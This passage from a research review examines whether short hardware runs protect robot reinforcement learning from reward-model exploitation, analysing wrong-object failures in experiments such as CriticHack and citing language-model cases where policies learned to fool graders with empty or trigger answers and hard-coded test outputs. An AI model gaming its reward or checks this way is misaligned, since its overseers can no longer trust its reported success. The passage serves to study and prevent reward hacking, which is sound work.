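| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | corn and lid, hardware | at least 25 (computed) | frequent, no rate given | 20% to 20% |
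| Person | monkey; drawer, hardware | at least 86 each (computed) | – | 5% to 75%; 10% to 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | monkey; drawer, hardware | at least 86 each (computed) | no rate reported | 5% to 50%; 10% to 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | monkey; drawer, hardware | at least 86 each (computed) | no rate reported | 5% to 10%; 10% to 45% |

The table mostly compares pretrained policies on hardware with untrained ones in simulation. The hardware policies with known starting success rates had all learned from demonstrations first. None of them finished below its starting rate and most improved considerably, while the simulated nut task ended without a single success, so the hardware results look milder. But most of the simulated policies started at zero, so their success rates could not fall.

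Comparisons of the same reward model across settings are also inconclusive. Robometer produced no false positives in the hardware bowl task, but its rewards made wrong-object failures more common in the simulated drawer task of *CriticHack*. This is consistent with the claim that hardware is safer, but RoboReward produced its clearest failures on hardware. For both models, the task and starting policy also differed between simulation and hardware.

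Few studies appear to hold the task, the reward model and the algorithm fixed across simulation and hardware, and none of those in the table does. The evidence so far doesn't establish that exploitation is milder on physical robots. However, false positives can dominate a short hardware run, and the choice of reward model can matter more than whether the run has a few dozen episodes or a few hundred.

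Researchers could test this without more robot time by measuring perceived and true success in long simulation runs, first after 150 episodes and again at the end. If the early policies showed little exploitation and the later ones showed a lot, with nothing else changed, that would be direct evidence that a small number of training episodes limits exploitation. If the gap between perceived and true success were already wide after 150 episodes, stopping there would probably do little to prevent exploitation on a physical robot with the same reward model and starting policy.

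## Failures the policy already makes, which need no search

Before reinforcement learning starts, some policies already make mistakes that their reward model scores highly, so training can reinforce those mistakes from the first few episodes. These policies are exceptions to Premise 2, which is that a robot has to search for behaviour that its reward model wrongly scores highly.

In the simulated drawer task in *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues' main policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes before any reinforcement learning, and the right one in 17.2%. By the discovery formula, a policy like this has a 78% chance of opening the wrong drawer at least once in its first ten episodes. One training round of 126 episodes would contain about 18 such episodes.

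Large pretrained policies seem prone to this kind of mistake too. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that still picked up the salad dressing when its instruction was a meaningless string of letters. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a test in which policies grasped the only object on the table almost regardless of the instruction, which often named a different object. In the hardware bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues list moving the wrong object among the errors of the policy they started from.

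### What training did on the drawer task

*CriticHack* uses a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of arm movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Luo and colleagues used PPO to adjust all 252 million parameters of the network that removes the noise. The reward model stayed fixed throughout the 40 rounds of each run.

They repeated the training with a ground-truth reward, the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They kept the initial policy, the algorithm and the number of episodes the same, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the reward. An episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 millimetres further out.

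The table shows changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test episodes per policy. The third row uses the full reward from Liang and colleagues' hardware runs.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with progress scores | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

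Robometer training produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than ground-truth training (95% margin ±3.8 points). The success rate still rose in every Robometer run, so a researcher tracking only that rate would have seen the policy improving.

Robometer could barely distinguish successes from wrong-object failures. Given a random success and a random wrong-object failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Across all failures, the figure was 85%, because five in six failures were of other kinds, mostly episodes in which the robot achieved very little, and Robometer scored successes above those 91% of the time.

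Luo and colleagues then rescored recorded episodes under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of episode scored close to zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes where the robot had opened the middle one. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on videos paired with instructions for other tasks, but most of those mismatches were probably easier to detect than one between two drawers in the same cabinet.

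A second initial policy gave a similar result on a different drawer layout. It started at 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures, and Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training and found that the policy had mostly learned to open some drawer instead of none. Across five runs, 302 episodes changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 changed from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the opposite way.

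### Why both outcomes grow

A standard result about KL penalties explains this pattern. Suppose training maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward for an episode, π₀ is the initial policy, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimization. The policy assigns a probability π(x) to each possible episode x, and these probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best choice by adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

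r(x) − β(log[π(x)/π₀(x)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each episode by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The formula is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory in the 2000s.

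To find how often an outcome c occurs after training, add up the probabilities of all the episodes that end that way. If p₀(c) is the base rate, the new rate is

p(c) = p₀(c) × E₀[e^(r/β) | c] / E₀[e^(r/β)],

where E₀ is an average over the initial policy's episodes. When optimization is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

Here r̄_c is the mean reward of episodes with outcome c, and r̄ is the mean over all episodes. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above average, even if successes score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

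Luo and colleagues give a more specific version of the rule, in which an outcome becomes more frequent when its mean reward exceeds that of the episodes it can replace. For the drawer policy, a wrong-object failure can replace any kind of episode, so its mean reward should be compared with the average over all episodes.

### A worked example

The following calculation is a simplification and does not come from *CriticHack*. It sets each episode's reward to the mean Robometer score for that episode's outcome under the initial policy. The mean is 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. The optimization strength, 1/β, is 2.

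| Outcome | Base rate | Mean reward | Factor e^(2r) | Rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Each value in the last column is the outcome's base rate times its factor, divided by 2.08, the sum of those products over the three outcomes. Both kinds of drawer-opening become more likely, and the low-scoring failures become less likely.

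This takes very little optimization. The KL divergence between the old and new outcome rates is about 0.1 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for running the initial policy twice and keeping the attempt with the higher score. A laboratory could get almost the same result that way. Under the same simplification, it would get 31% successes, 21% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures.

The five Robometer runs ended at about 27%, 25% and 48%. This doesn't test the formula, because a strength of 2 is just a value that gives changes of about the right size. Luo and colleagues tested it properly by reweighting the initial policy's 512 episodes until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The average increases over eight runs, including three repeats, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was almost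 exactly right about success but underestimated the exploit. It can only shift probability among behaviours the initial policy already has, while training can also make the robot better at opening the wrong drawer.

The 0.1 nats is a lower bound on how far the policy moved, because it counts only changes in the three outcome rates. Luo and colleagues measured about 2.5 nats per decision for these runs, or roughly 185 nats over the 75 decisions in an episode. Their measurement counts every step of noise removal, and the noise added at each step is small, so even slight changes in movement produce a large KL. The lower bound still shows that a KL limit loose enough for the robot to learn the task would not exclude this exploit.

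Stronger optimization can make wrong-object failures more common. In the simplified example, they peak at about 37% when 1/β is near 9, then slowly decline because successes score slightly higher. If the wrong drawer scores higher than the right one, the success rate eventually falls. This happened when Luo and colleagues trained only the selector of noise patterns. In all five drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-object failures ended at 75% or more of test episodes, while success fell from 13–34% to 6–9%.

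### Rare exploits respond differently

The same formula supports premise 2 when the exploit is rare. Suppose an exploit scores 0.61 but occurs once in 10,000 episodes, and all other failures score 0.18. At a strength of 2, the exploit's rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.02%. Even with a perfect score of 1, it would reach only 0.04%. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour's rate changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. That product is about 1,200 times larger for the wrong drawer than for the rare exploit.

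Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this contrast on language models. They trained a small model on maths problems, with a second model judging its answers. Some judge models accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". In one run with an unmodified policy, the 14 known kinds of worthless answer appeared only 5 times in 76,800 responses, and the policy never learned to exploit them.

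Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy to give these answers more often, with each kind making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. The policy went on to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first answer it exploited was the one with the highest exposure (the base rate multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate). In just 6 of those runs, it was also the answer that the judge accepted most often. A reward model's worst flaw may therefore matter less than a moderate flaw that the policy often triggers.

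The experiment also gives some evidence that short runs limit exploitation. Exploitation set in only after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the worthless answer. If the drawer policy needed as many rewards from wrong-object failures, it would take about 2,700 to 9,300 episodes at the rate it initially earns them, far more than most hardware runs collect. On that calculation, a small number of episodes would protect against common exploits as well as rare ones.

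However, the number of rewards needed depends heavily on the training algorithm. Liang and colleagues' robot learned the bowl task from progress scores and only 18 detected successes. An algorithm that learns the intended task from 18 examples could presumably learn a mistake from a similar number, so the thresholds Lyu and colleagues found don't apply to robots.

All the exploitation in their experiment occurred on hard problems. GRPO, their training algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a rewarded answer gets more weight when most of the others fail. An accepted exploit carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The drawer policy was in a similar position because more than two-thirds of its episodes were low-scoring failures. A robot that already succeeds most of the time would gain less from the same mistake.

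However, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, found that policies that cheated more often at the start didn't always become dominated by cheating sooner. In one setting, programs with hard-coded answers came to dominate, although they were initially much rarer than other faulty programs that passed the visible tests. More attempts per problem could also make cheating happen sooner, probably because the policy was more likely to find a loophole. This directly supports premise 2, at least for rare exploits in language models.

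A policy that never samples an exploit may still be very vulnerable to it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while a 7-billion-parameter model did so only after fine-tuning had prepared it. The larger model's cheating rate then peaked at about 96%, compared with about 60% for the smaller one. For a robot, the equivalent risk is a new set of demonstrations that happens to include the exploit.

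### How soon the failure grows

Luo and colleagues tested the second initial policy's runs after every ten rounds. The changes are averages over five runs.

| Episodes | Success | Wrong-object failures | KL per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.46 |
| 2,520 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.01 |
| 3,780 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.62 |
| 5,040 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.15 |

Both outcomes were already higher at the earliest checkpoint. But a rise of 0.7 points is about 18 extra failures in 2,560 test episodes, which could easily be chance. That checkpoint also comes after more episodes than most hardware runs collect. So *CriticHack* does not show that wrong-object failures would grow noticeably within, say, 500 episodes of this algorithm.

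The policy had hardly learned the task by then either. Under the reweighting rule, a mistake that scores about as well as a success should become more common at a similar relative rate. The number of episodes then matters only through how much the policy has learned. Hardware methods often learn a task within a few hundred episodes, so they could probably amplify a common mistake just as quickly. Stopping early would limit the mistake mostly by limiting how well the policy learns the task.

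Distance from the initial policy doesn't explain the difference between rewards. Luo and colleagues also trained policies using as the reward a classifier they had fitted to simulator records of success and failure. Those policies moved slightly further, at 2.45 nats per decision, and their success rate rose by about 16 points, yet their wrong-object failures fell by about 1 point.

### When training removes a common failure

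A failure that is common at the start won't necessarily become more common. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. In a wrong-object failure, it puts a second cube, the decoy, there instead. Luo and colleagues trained the initial policy on 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. This policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of which cube was there.

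Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions. Because the policy was choosing between positions, the main alternative to a decoy stack was a correct stack rather than the other failures. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that decoy stacks would become more common only if the decoy was in the higher-scoring position.

They predicted the results for three arrangements before training, and all three predictions were right. With a reddish decoy in the higher-scoring position, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero. In the third arrangement, the decoy was back in the higher-scoring position but was blue in half of the episodes. Robometer gave blue decoys low scores, so the target's position scored higher on average, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Training with the ground-truth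 reward instead eliminated wrong-object stacks in both of the first two arrangements.

All three arrangements used the same algorithm, reward model and number of episodes (5,040 per run), and they started with nearly the same failure rate. Swapping two cubes determined whether the exploit took over or disappeared. A difference this small could easily distort a comparison between simulation and hardware, even if both used the same number of episodes.

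### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues also ran their drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. They tested the initial policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained with the ground-truth reward. They ran 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward, interleaved in random order. All the reinforcement learning had taken place in simulation.

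The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The policies trained with Robometer did so in 24.2%, and those trained with the ground-truth reward in 10.0%, a difference of 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground-truth reward, so the exploit grew alongside real improvement on hardware too.

This test shows that the exploit works on a physical robot and doesn't depend on a flaw in the simulator's physics. The reward model also makes the same mistake on videos of physical trials. When Luo and colleagues used it to score the initial policy's trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10.

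The policies had already learned the exploit over 5,040 simulated episodes, so the result does not show that training on the physical robot would have found or strengthened it. A run on the robot might stop before the change became visible, or its safety limits might keep the arm away from the upper drawer.

But at a base rate of 8.3%, a run of 50 episodes has about a 99% chance of including at least one wrong-object failure, so it would not have to search long for the exploit. Applying the reweighting formula to the physical trials, again with 1/β equal to 2, gives about 16% success and 21% wrong-object failures. The exploit would become more common than the intended behaviour because Robometer scored it higher on real video. This projection is rough because it is based on only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

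### Testing and repairing the reward

Researchers can use the rule to check a reward before any training. They run the initial policy, label the outcome of each episode, and compare the mean reward of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward, and its prediction held in all nine. They made seven of the nine predictions before training.

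It is hard to decide which episodes compete. In the stacking arrangement with the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34. The drawer task's version of the rule would have wrongly predicted that they would become more frequent. The correct prediction depended on knowing that the policy chose by position. Someone checking a new task would first have to study how the policy behaves, and might get it wrong.

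*CriticHack* used between 120 and 512 episodes for the check, which is far fewer than 5,040 but as long as many hardware runs. However, a failure common enough to need no search should also show up in a much smaller test. For example, fifty episodes of the main drawer policy would contain about seven wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to remove the incentive. After each simulated episode, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored those. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the drawer looked untouched. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical arm. The method needs a simulator that can restore and re-render each scene, so it doesn't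 directly help a robot that trains on hardware.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed badly on the drawer task. The robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

### How far the result extends

*CriticHack* covers two simulated tasks, with between one and eight runs per reward, and its hardware test covers only the drawer task. The design also made wrong-object failures common, because the upper drawer already stood partly open and half of the stacking demonstrations showed the wrong cube. The experiments show what training does to a mistake that the policy already makes and the reward scores highly, but they can't show how often ordinary robot policies start with such a mistake.

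The policies were also specific to their tasks. A large pretrained policy might follow the instruction better, although the tests with nonsense instructions and missing objects give little reason to expect it. The most useful missing experiment would be to train the drawer policy on the physical arm with Robometer's rewards for a few hundred episodes and count wrong-object failures before and after training. A second set of runs with human rewards would show whether the reward model caused any increase.

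## Other reasons exploitation can look mild on hardware

Premise 4 is that exploitation looks milder on hardware because of the small number of episodes, and not because of something else about hardware. But hardware runs also tend to have different rewards, closer human supervision, and less freedom for the robot to move. Any of these could keep exploitation down even in a long run. Exploitation may also occur on hardware without anyone measuring it.

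### Rewards built for one task

Many of the most successful hardware runs did not use a general-purpose reward model. HIL-SERL, which learned most of its assembly tasks within a few hours, has a separate success classifier for nearly every task. To train each classifier, Luo and colleagues steered the robot through the task by remote control and pressed a button whenever it was complete. This took about five minutes and produced roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 other images. For some tasks, they added images that the classifier had wrongly accepted or rejected. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task. For the Jenga task, a person scored each episode instead.

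Classifiers with these accuracies can still produce many false positives. With 1,000 failure images and 200 success images, a classifier that rejected every image would be 83% accurate. If a classifier were 97% accurate on the same images and all its errors were false positives, it would accept 3.6% of the failure images. If errors were also independent, about 97% of failed 100-step episodes would contain at least one false positive. The memory card classifier was 97% accurate, yet the policy trained with it succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials. Its errors may have been mostly missed successes, or false positives just before the card was fully inserted, which do little harm.

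*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL and lets the operator guide the arm by hand. For each task, Johannsmeier and Narang collected about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images to train a success classifier. They deliberately included hard negatives, which are failures that look like successes, such as a part that is only partly inserted or sits unevenly, or a memory card touching the wrong slot. They froze the classifier before reinforcement learning and counted an image as a success only if its score exceeded 0.85. They write that the hard negatives reduce false positives, but they don't report error rates with and without them. Better evidence comes from Schroeder and colleagues, who found that exploitation became much more common when they removed realistic failures from a reward model's training data.

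A general-purpose reward model has usually not been trained on failures from the scene where it is used. In Liang and colleagues' bowl experiment, RoboReward passed episodes that it should have rejected. A classifier trained on a few hundred images of the robot handling the wrong objects would probably have rejected most of them.

Some systems also correct the classifier during the run. *SERL* (2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, describes VICE, which labels every state the policy visits as a failure and retrains the classifier after each iteration. A false positive that the policy keeps producing therefore becomes less rewarding. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* has a user correct the classifier instead. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user the new image with the highest classifier score and asks whether the task is complete. Only high-scoring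 images can be false positives, so this finds exploits with just 25 to 75 questions per run. The paper evidently doesn't treat its short hardware runs, which lasted one to four hours, as safe on their own, since it warns that policies "quickly capitalize on any imperfections in the learned classifier".

Success at some tasks is hard to judge even with a dedicated classifier. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to practise folding socks and learn by imitating its own successful attempts. Simple rules about the sock's shape and area had false-positive and false-negative rates of around 20%. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts still had a validation error of about 15%. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is hard to recognize without depth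 information.

The initial policy folded the sock correctly about 30% of the time. If the classifier misjudged 15% of successes and 15% of failures, it would accept 36% of attempts, and 29% of the accepted attempts would be failures. Reinforcement learning on this reward could easily make Z-folds more common.

Mirchandani and colleagues gave up on sock folding and eventually moved to tasks such as hanging a roll of tape on a hook, where a simple colour check detected success almost without error. They also note that many earlier studies of real-world reinforcement learning chose tasks whose success was easy to detect. Tasks with easily fooled rewards are therefore less likely to appear in the hardware literature, and this selection effect could make published hardware runs look safe regardless of how many episodes they contained.

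Average error rates don't show whether a policy can exploit a reward, because consistent errors that the policy can reach are much more dangerous than scattered ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic graders used to train language models, describes a grader that gave false positives when the word "python" appeared. Training against it cut the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger produced a false positive only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. In another experiment in the review, randomly flipping the grades of up to 40% of questions mostly slowed training or made the results somewhat worse, though one model collapsed at 30%.

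Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of the number of episodes by training a simulated policy for thousands of episodes against a frozen classifier trained on hard negatives. If exploitation stayed rare, that would suggest better rewards also account for some of the good results on hardware.

### People who correct the robot

During HIL-SERL training, an operator watches the robot and takes control if it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. The training program stores these corrections with the original demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store. Human-guided movements therefore strongly influence the policy even when the robot acts mostly on its own.

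An operator could interrupt an exploit without realizing that the reward is wrong. Liu and colleagues identified the situations in which HIL-SERL needs human intervention, including one where the arm's movements shrink until it hovers around a single spot. A policy that had learned to hold a falsely rewarded pose would look much the same, and the operator would probably move the arm away.

False positives can also be easy to notice. *HACTS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used HIL-SERL's classifier recipe to train a robot to close a bin, and an episode ended as soon as the classifier detected success. A false positive would end the episode while the bin was visibly open. The operator could then stop the run, add the misleading images to the classifier's training data and start again. If only the final run appeared in the paper, readers would see no exploitation. The papers on HIL-SERL and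 PAKT don't report how often anyone restarted a run for this reason.

The HIL-SERL policies trained without human corrections did much worse on memory card insertion and the dashboard task, as described earlier, but the policy for a third task, flipping an object in a pan, still succeeded in every trial. That policy had 200 demonstrations and a 97%-accurate classifier, so it didn't need corrections to avoid exploiting its reward. In the other two tasks, the robot may have failed to find the right movement rather than exploited the reward, so those results don't show that corrections prevent exploitation. Comparing the classifier's scores with true success during those runs would show which happened.

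Johannsmeier and Narang also compared two ways of correcting the robot while keeping the controller fixed. Guiding the arm by hand instead of with a 3D mouse reduced the total number of interventions by 34% to 64%, and final success stayed between 98% and 100%. This suggests that a large cut in supervision doesn't necessarily lead to exploitation when the classifier is good. However, one operator made all the corrections, and every run still included many of them.

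In some hardware runs, including AutoSERL's, people supply the reward, so there is no learned reward for the policy to exploit. These runs should not count as evidence that training on few episodes prevents such exploitation.

The effect of corrections could also be tested in simulation. A script with access to the objects' true positions could take the operator's place, intervening in only some runs. If exploitation appeared only in the runs without interventions, supervision would be a better explanation than the number of episodes.

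### Restricted movement

The set-up of a hardware task can make some exploits impossible. In all four PAKT tasks, the gripper already holds the part when the episode begins, so the robot can't pick up the wrong one. The wrong-object failures that increased in *CriticHack* could not occur there, regardless of the number of episodes. The robot could still try the wrong memory slot, which is one of the mistakes the hard negatives cover.

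HIL-SERL policies also start close to the correct behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave them 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and usually varied the hand's starting position by only a few centimetres. The cameras therefore mostly record scenes like those in the classifier's training images.

Force limits also rule out some exploits. HIL-SERL's controller pulls the hand towards its target like a spring and limits how far that spring can stretch. In the version that Johannsmeier and Narang tested, the stiffness was 3,000 newtons per metre and the maximum stretch was between 1.6 and 7.5 millimetres, depending on the direction. The controller could pull with at most about 5 to 23 newtons, so the robot could not carry out any exploit that required more force.

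Speed limits are much less restrictive. On the memory card task, PAKT limited the hand to 5 centimetres a second along each axis. An episode could last 20 seconds, long enough for the hand to travel a metre, so the speed limit alone would not keep the robot away from a nearby object.

These restrictions make an exploit less likely in each episode, so they can protect long runs as well as short ones. Researchers could measure their effect by giving a simulated robot the same demonstrations, starting positions and force limits, then training it for thousands of episodes. They could also widen the workspace on a physical robot without changing the number of episodes.

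### Unexpected behaviour in real physics

The simulator bugs mentioned earlier can make simulation look worse for reasons unrelated to the number of episodes. But physical hardware can also produce unexpected solutions.

A well-known example dates from 2002. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. A computer generated arrangements of ten transistors, tested them on a physical circuit board and kept the best for further changes. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz, and the score for frequencies above 60 hertz was

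a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the signal's average amplitude, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so Layzell included the amplitude term to get evolution started by rewarding any strong output, even noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals only had to stay steady for the two milliseconds of the test. Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

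This example shows that real physics can provide shortcuts that a designer would not think to exclude. However, the computer scored a measured voltage with a fixed, loosely written formula. It used no learned reward model that could misread an image, so the example provides no evidence about how often a robot can fool a camera-based reward.

Bird and Layzell's experiment is also compatible with the argument that small samples limit exploitation. Setting up and testing one circuit took roughly 8 milliseconds, not counting the rest of the computation, so the hardware could in principle test hundreds of thousands of circuits in an hour. A robot arm would need months for that many attempts. But Bird and Layzell did not vary the number of tests, so we can't tell whether a shorter search would have missed the radio.

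### Too few evaluation trials

Even a policy that regularly exploits its reward may not do so in a short evaluation. If researchers run n independent trials and see no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. For 20 trials this is about 14%.

| Trials | Highest exploit rate consistent with seeing none | Example of an evaluation this size |
|---|---|---|
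| 10 | 26% | Xu and colleagues, HACTS |
| 20 | 14% | Lee and colleagues, RoboReward on hardware |
| 50 | 5.8% | Liu and colleagues, AutoSERL |
| 100 | 3.0% | Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL; Johannsmeier and Narang, PAKT |
| 512 | 0.6% | Luo and colleagues, *CriticHack* in simulation |

The initial drawer policy in *CriticHack* opened the wrong drawer about that often, so 20 trials would have about a 5% chance of showing no such failures.

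HIL-SERL's results are much more convincing than those of HACTS. A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials probably fails less than 3% of the time for any reason, so exploitation can't be common. The HACTS policy improved from 5 successes in 10 trials to 8 in 10, but a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the true success rate had not changed.

Detecting an increase in exploitation takes even more trials than detecting that an exploit exists. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer training caused a rise from about 14% to about 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need roughly 200 trials of each policy. The trials would also have to record the kind of failure, because the success rate rose in that experiment too.

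Failures may also be missed or go unreported. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language-model experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed after the policy found false positives, 88% of which were empty answers. If a robot method failed that often, a paper with a single run would have a 50% chance of showing no problem. Three of the four PAKT tasks have only one run per method. A team whose run collapsed might fix the set-up and try again before publishing.

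Deng and colleagues likewise found that the start of reward hacking in language models depends partly on chance and partly on details of the training procedure. For example, presenting easier problems before harder ones made hacking worse. One successful robot run therefore can't rule out exploitation under the same method, let alone a slightly different one. Reporting every run, including abandoned ones, would show how much selection affects the hardware literature.

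### Varying only the number of episodes

Of these explanations, differences in the reward have the best experimental support, because changing only the reward altered the results in both the bowl and drawer experiments. A similarly controlled test of premise 4 could compare runs of 500 and 5,000 episodes on a physical arm, using the same task, reward and training algorithm.

The starting policy, workspace and force limits would also have to stay the same. The reward model would remain frozen, and nobody would correct the robot or restart a run because it had found an exploit. A sensor on the drawer could measure true success without relying on the reward model.

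The test also needs a rare exploit, because a common one would appear in both groups of runs. A suitable exploit would be a failure that scores well but occurs in roughly one episode in 1,000 at the start. It would probably not appear in a run of 500 episodes but would almost certainly appear in a run of 5,000. The experimenters could estimate its frequency in a simulated copy of the scene before using the robot.

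Longer runs usually include more training updates as well as more episodes. To separate the two effects, the experimenters could continue training copies of the policies from the 500-episode runs on the stored data until they had received as many updates as the policies in the 5,000-episode runs. This would require an algorithm that can reuse old data.

Each group would need several runs. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues compared five runs with Robometer to five with the ground-truth reward, and an exact permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008. This test checks how unusual the observed split is among all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five. With three runs per group, there are only 20 ways, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.1. With four runs per group, the minimum is about 0.03.

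The final evaluation should test all the policies in random order, because physical conditions can change over time. When Mirchandani and colleagues ran a fixed policy for hanging an oven mitt on a hook, its success rate fell significantly over several hundred attempts in a day, then recovered after the mitt had been left unused for several hours. If the experimenters tested the long-run policies last, they could mistake a similar change for an effect of training.

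Four runs of each length would take 22,000 training episodes. Evaluation would add 800 trials, with 50 for each trained policy and 200 for the initial policy. At 75 episodes an hour, the rate in Schroeder and colleagues' hardware runs, the whole experiment would take about 300 hours. That is a lot of robot time but not unrealistic, since Mirchandani and colleagues collected more than 100 hours of autonomous robot data and ran over 10,000 real-world evaluation trials.

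If premise 4 is correct, the exploit should stay rare after 500 episodes, even with the extra updates, and become common after 5,000. If it spreads during the extra updates, limited training, rather than the small number of episodes, kept it rare in the short runs. If it is still rare after 5,000 episodes, something other than a shortage of episodes is preventing exploitation in that set-up.

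## What changes when fleets of robots collect the data

Testing premise 4 with 22,000 training episodes would take one arm about 300 hours. At the same pace, 96 arms could collect those episodes in about three hours. Premise 5 is that small samples give less protection against reward exploitation as robot fleets and world models multiply the available experience. The arithmetic supports the part about fleets, but experimental support is much harder to find because the largest fleets have not trained on a learned reward model's scores.

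### How many episodes a fleet collects

If 96 robots ran one-minute episodes around the clock, they would complete 138,240 episodes a day (96 × 1,440). That is 276 times as many as in a 500-episode run on one robot, and 27 times as many as in the simulated drawer run in *CriticHack*.

Real fleets are slower. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 96 two-armed robots packed phones into boxes, completing 9,834 episodes in 6.9 hours, excluding a lunch break. Each robot took about four minutes per episode, including resets. Faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, but on average only 65 robots were moving at any moment, mostly because the others were waiting between episodes. At that pace, the fleet would produce about 34,000 episodes in 24 hours.

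The table's third column shows how rare an exploit can be and still have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, assuming its frequency stays constant. The last column shows how many times an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 episodes is expected to appear.

| Source of episodes | Episodes | Rarest exploit likely to appear | Appearances of a 1-in-10,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, typical run | 500 | 1 in 170 | 0.05 |
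| *CriticHack*, simulated drawer | 5,040 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.5 |
| 96 robots, 6.9 hours | 9,834 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 |
| 96 robots, 24 hours at the same pace | 34,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 3.4 |
| 96 robots, 24 hours of one-minute episodes | 138,240 | 1 in 46,000 | 14 |
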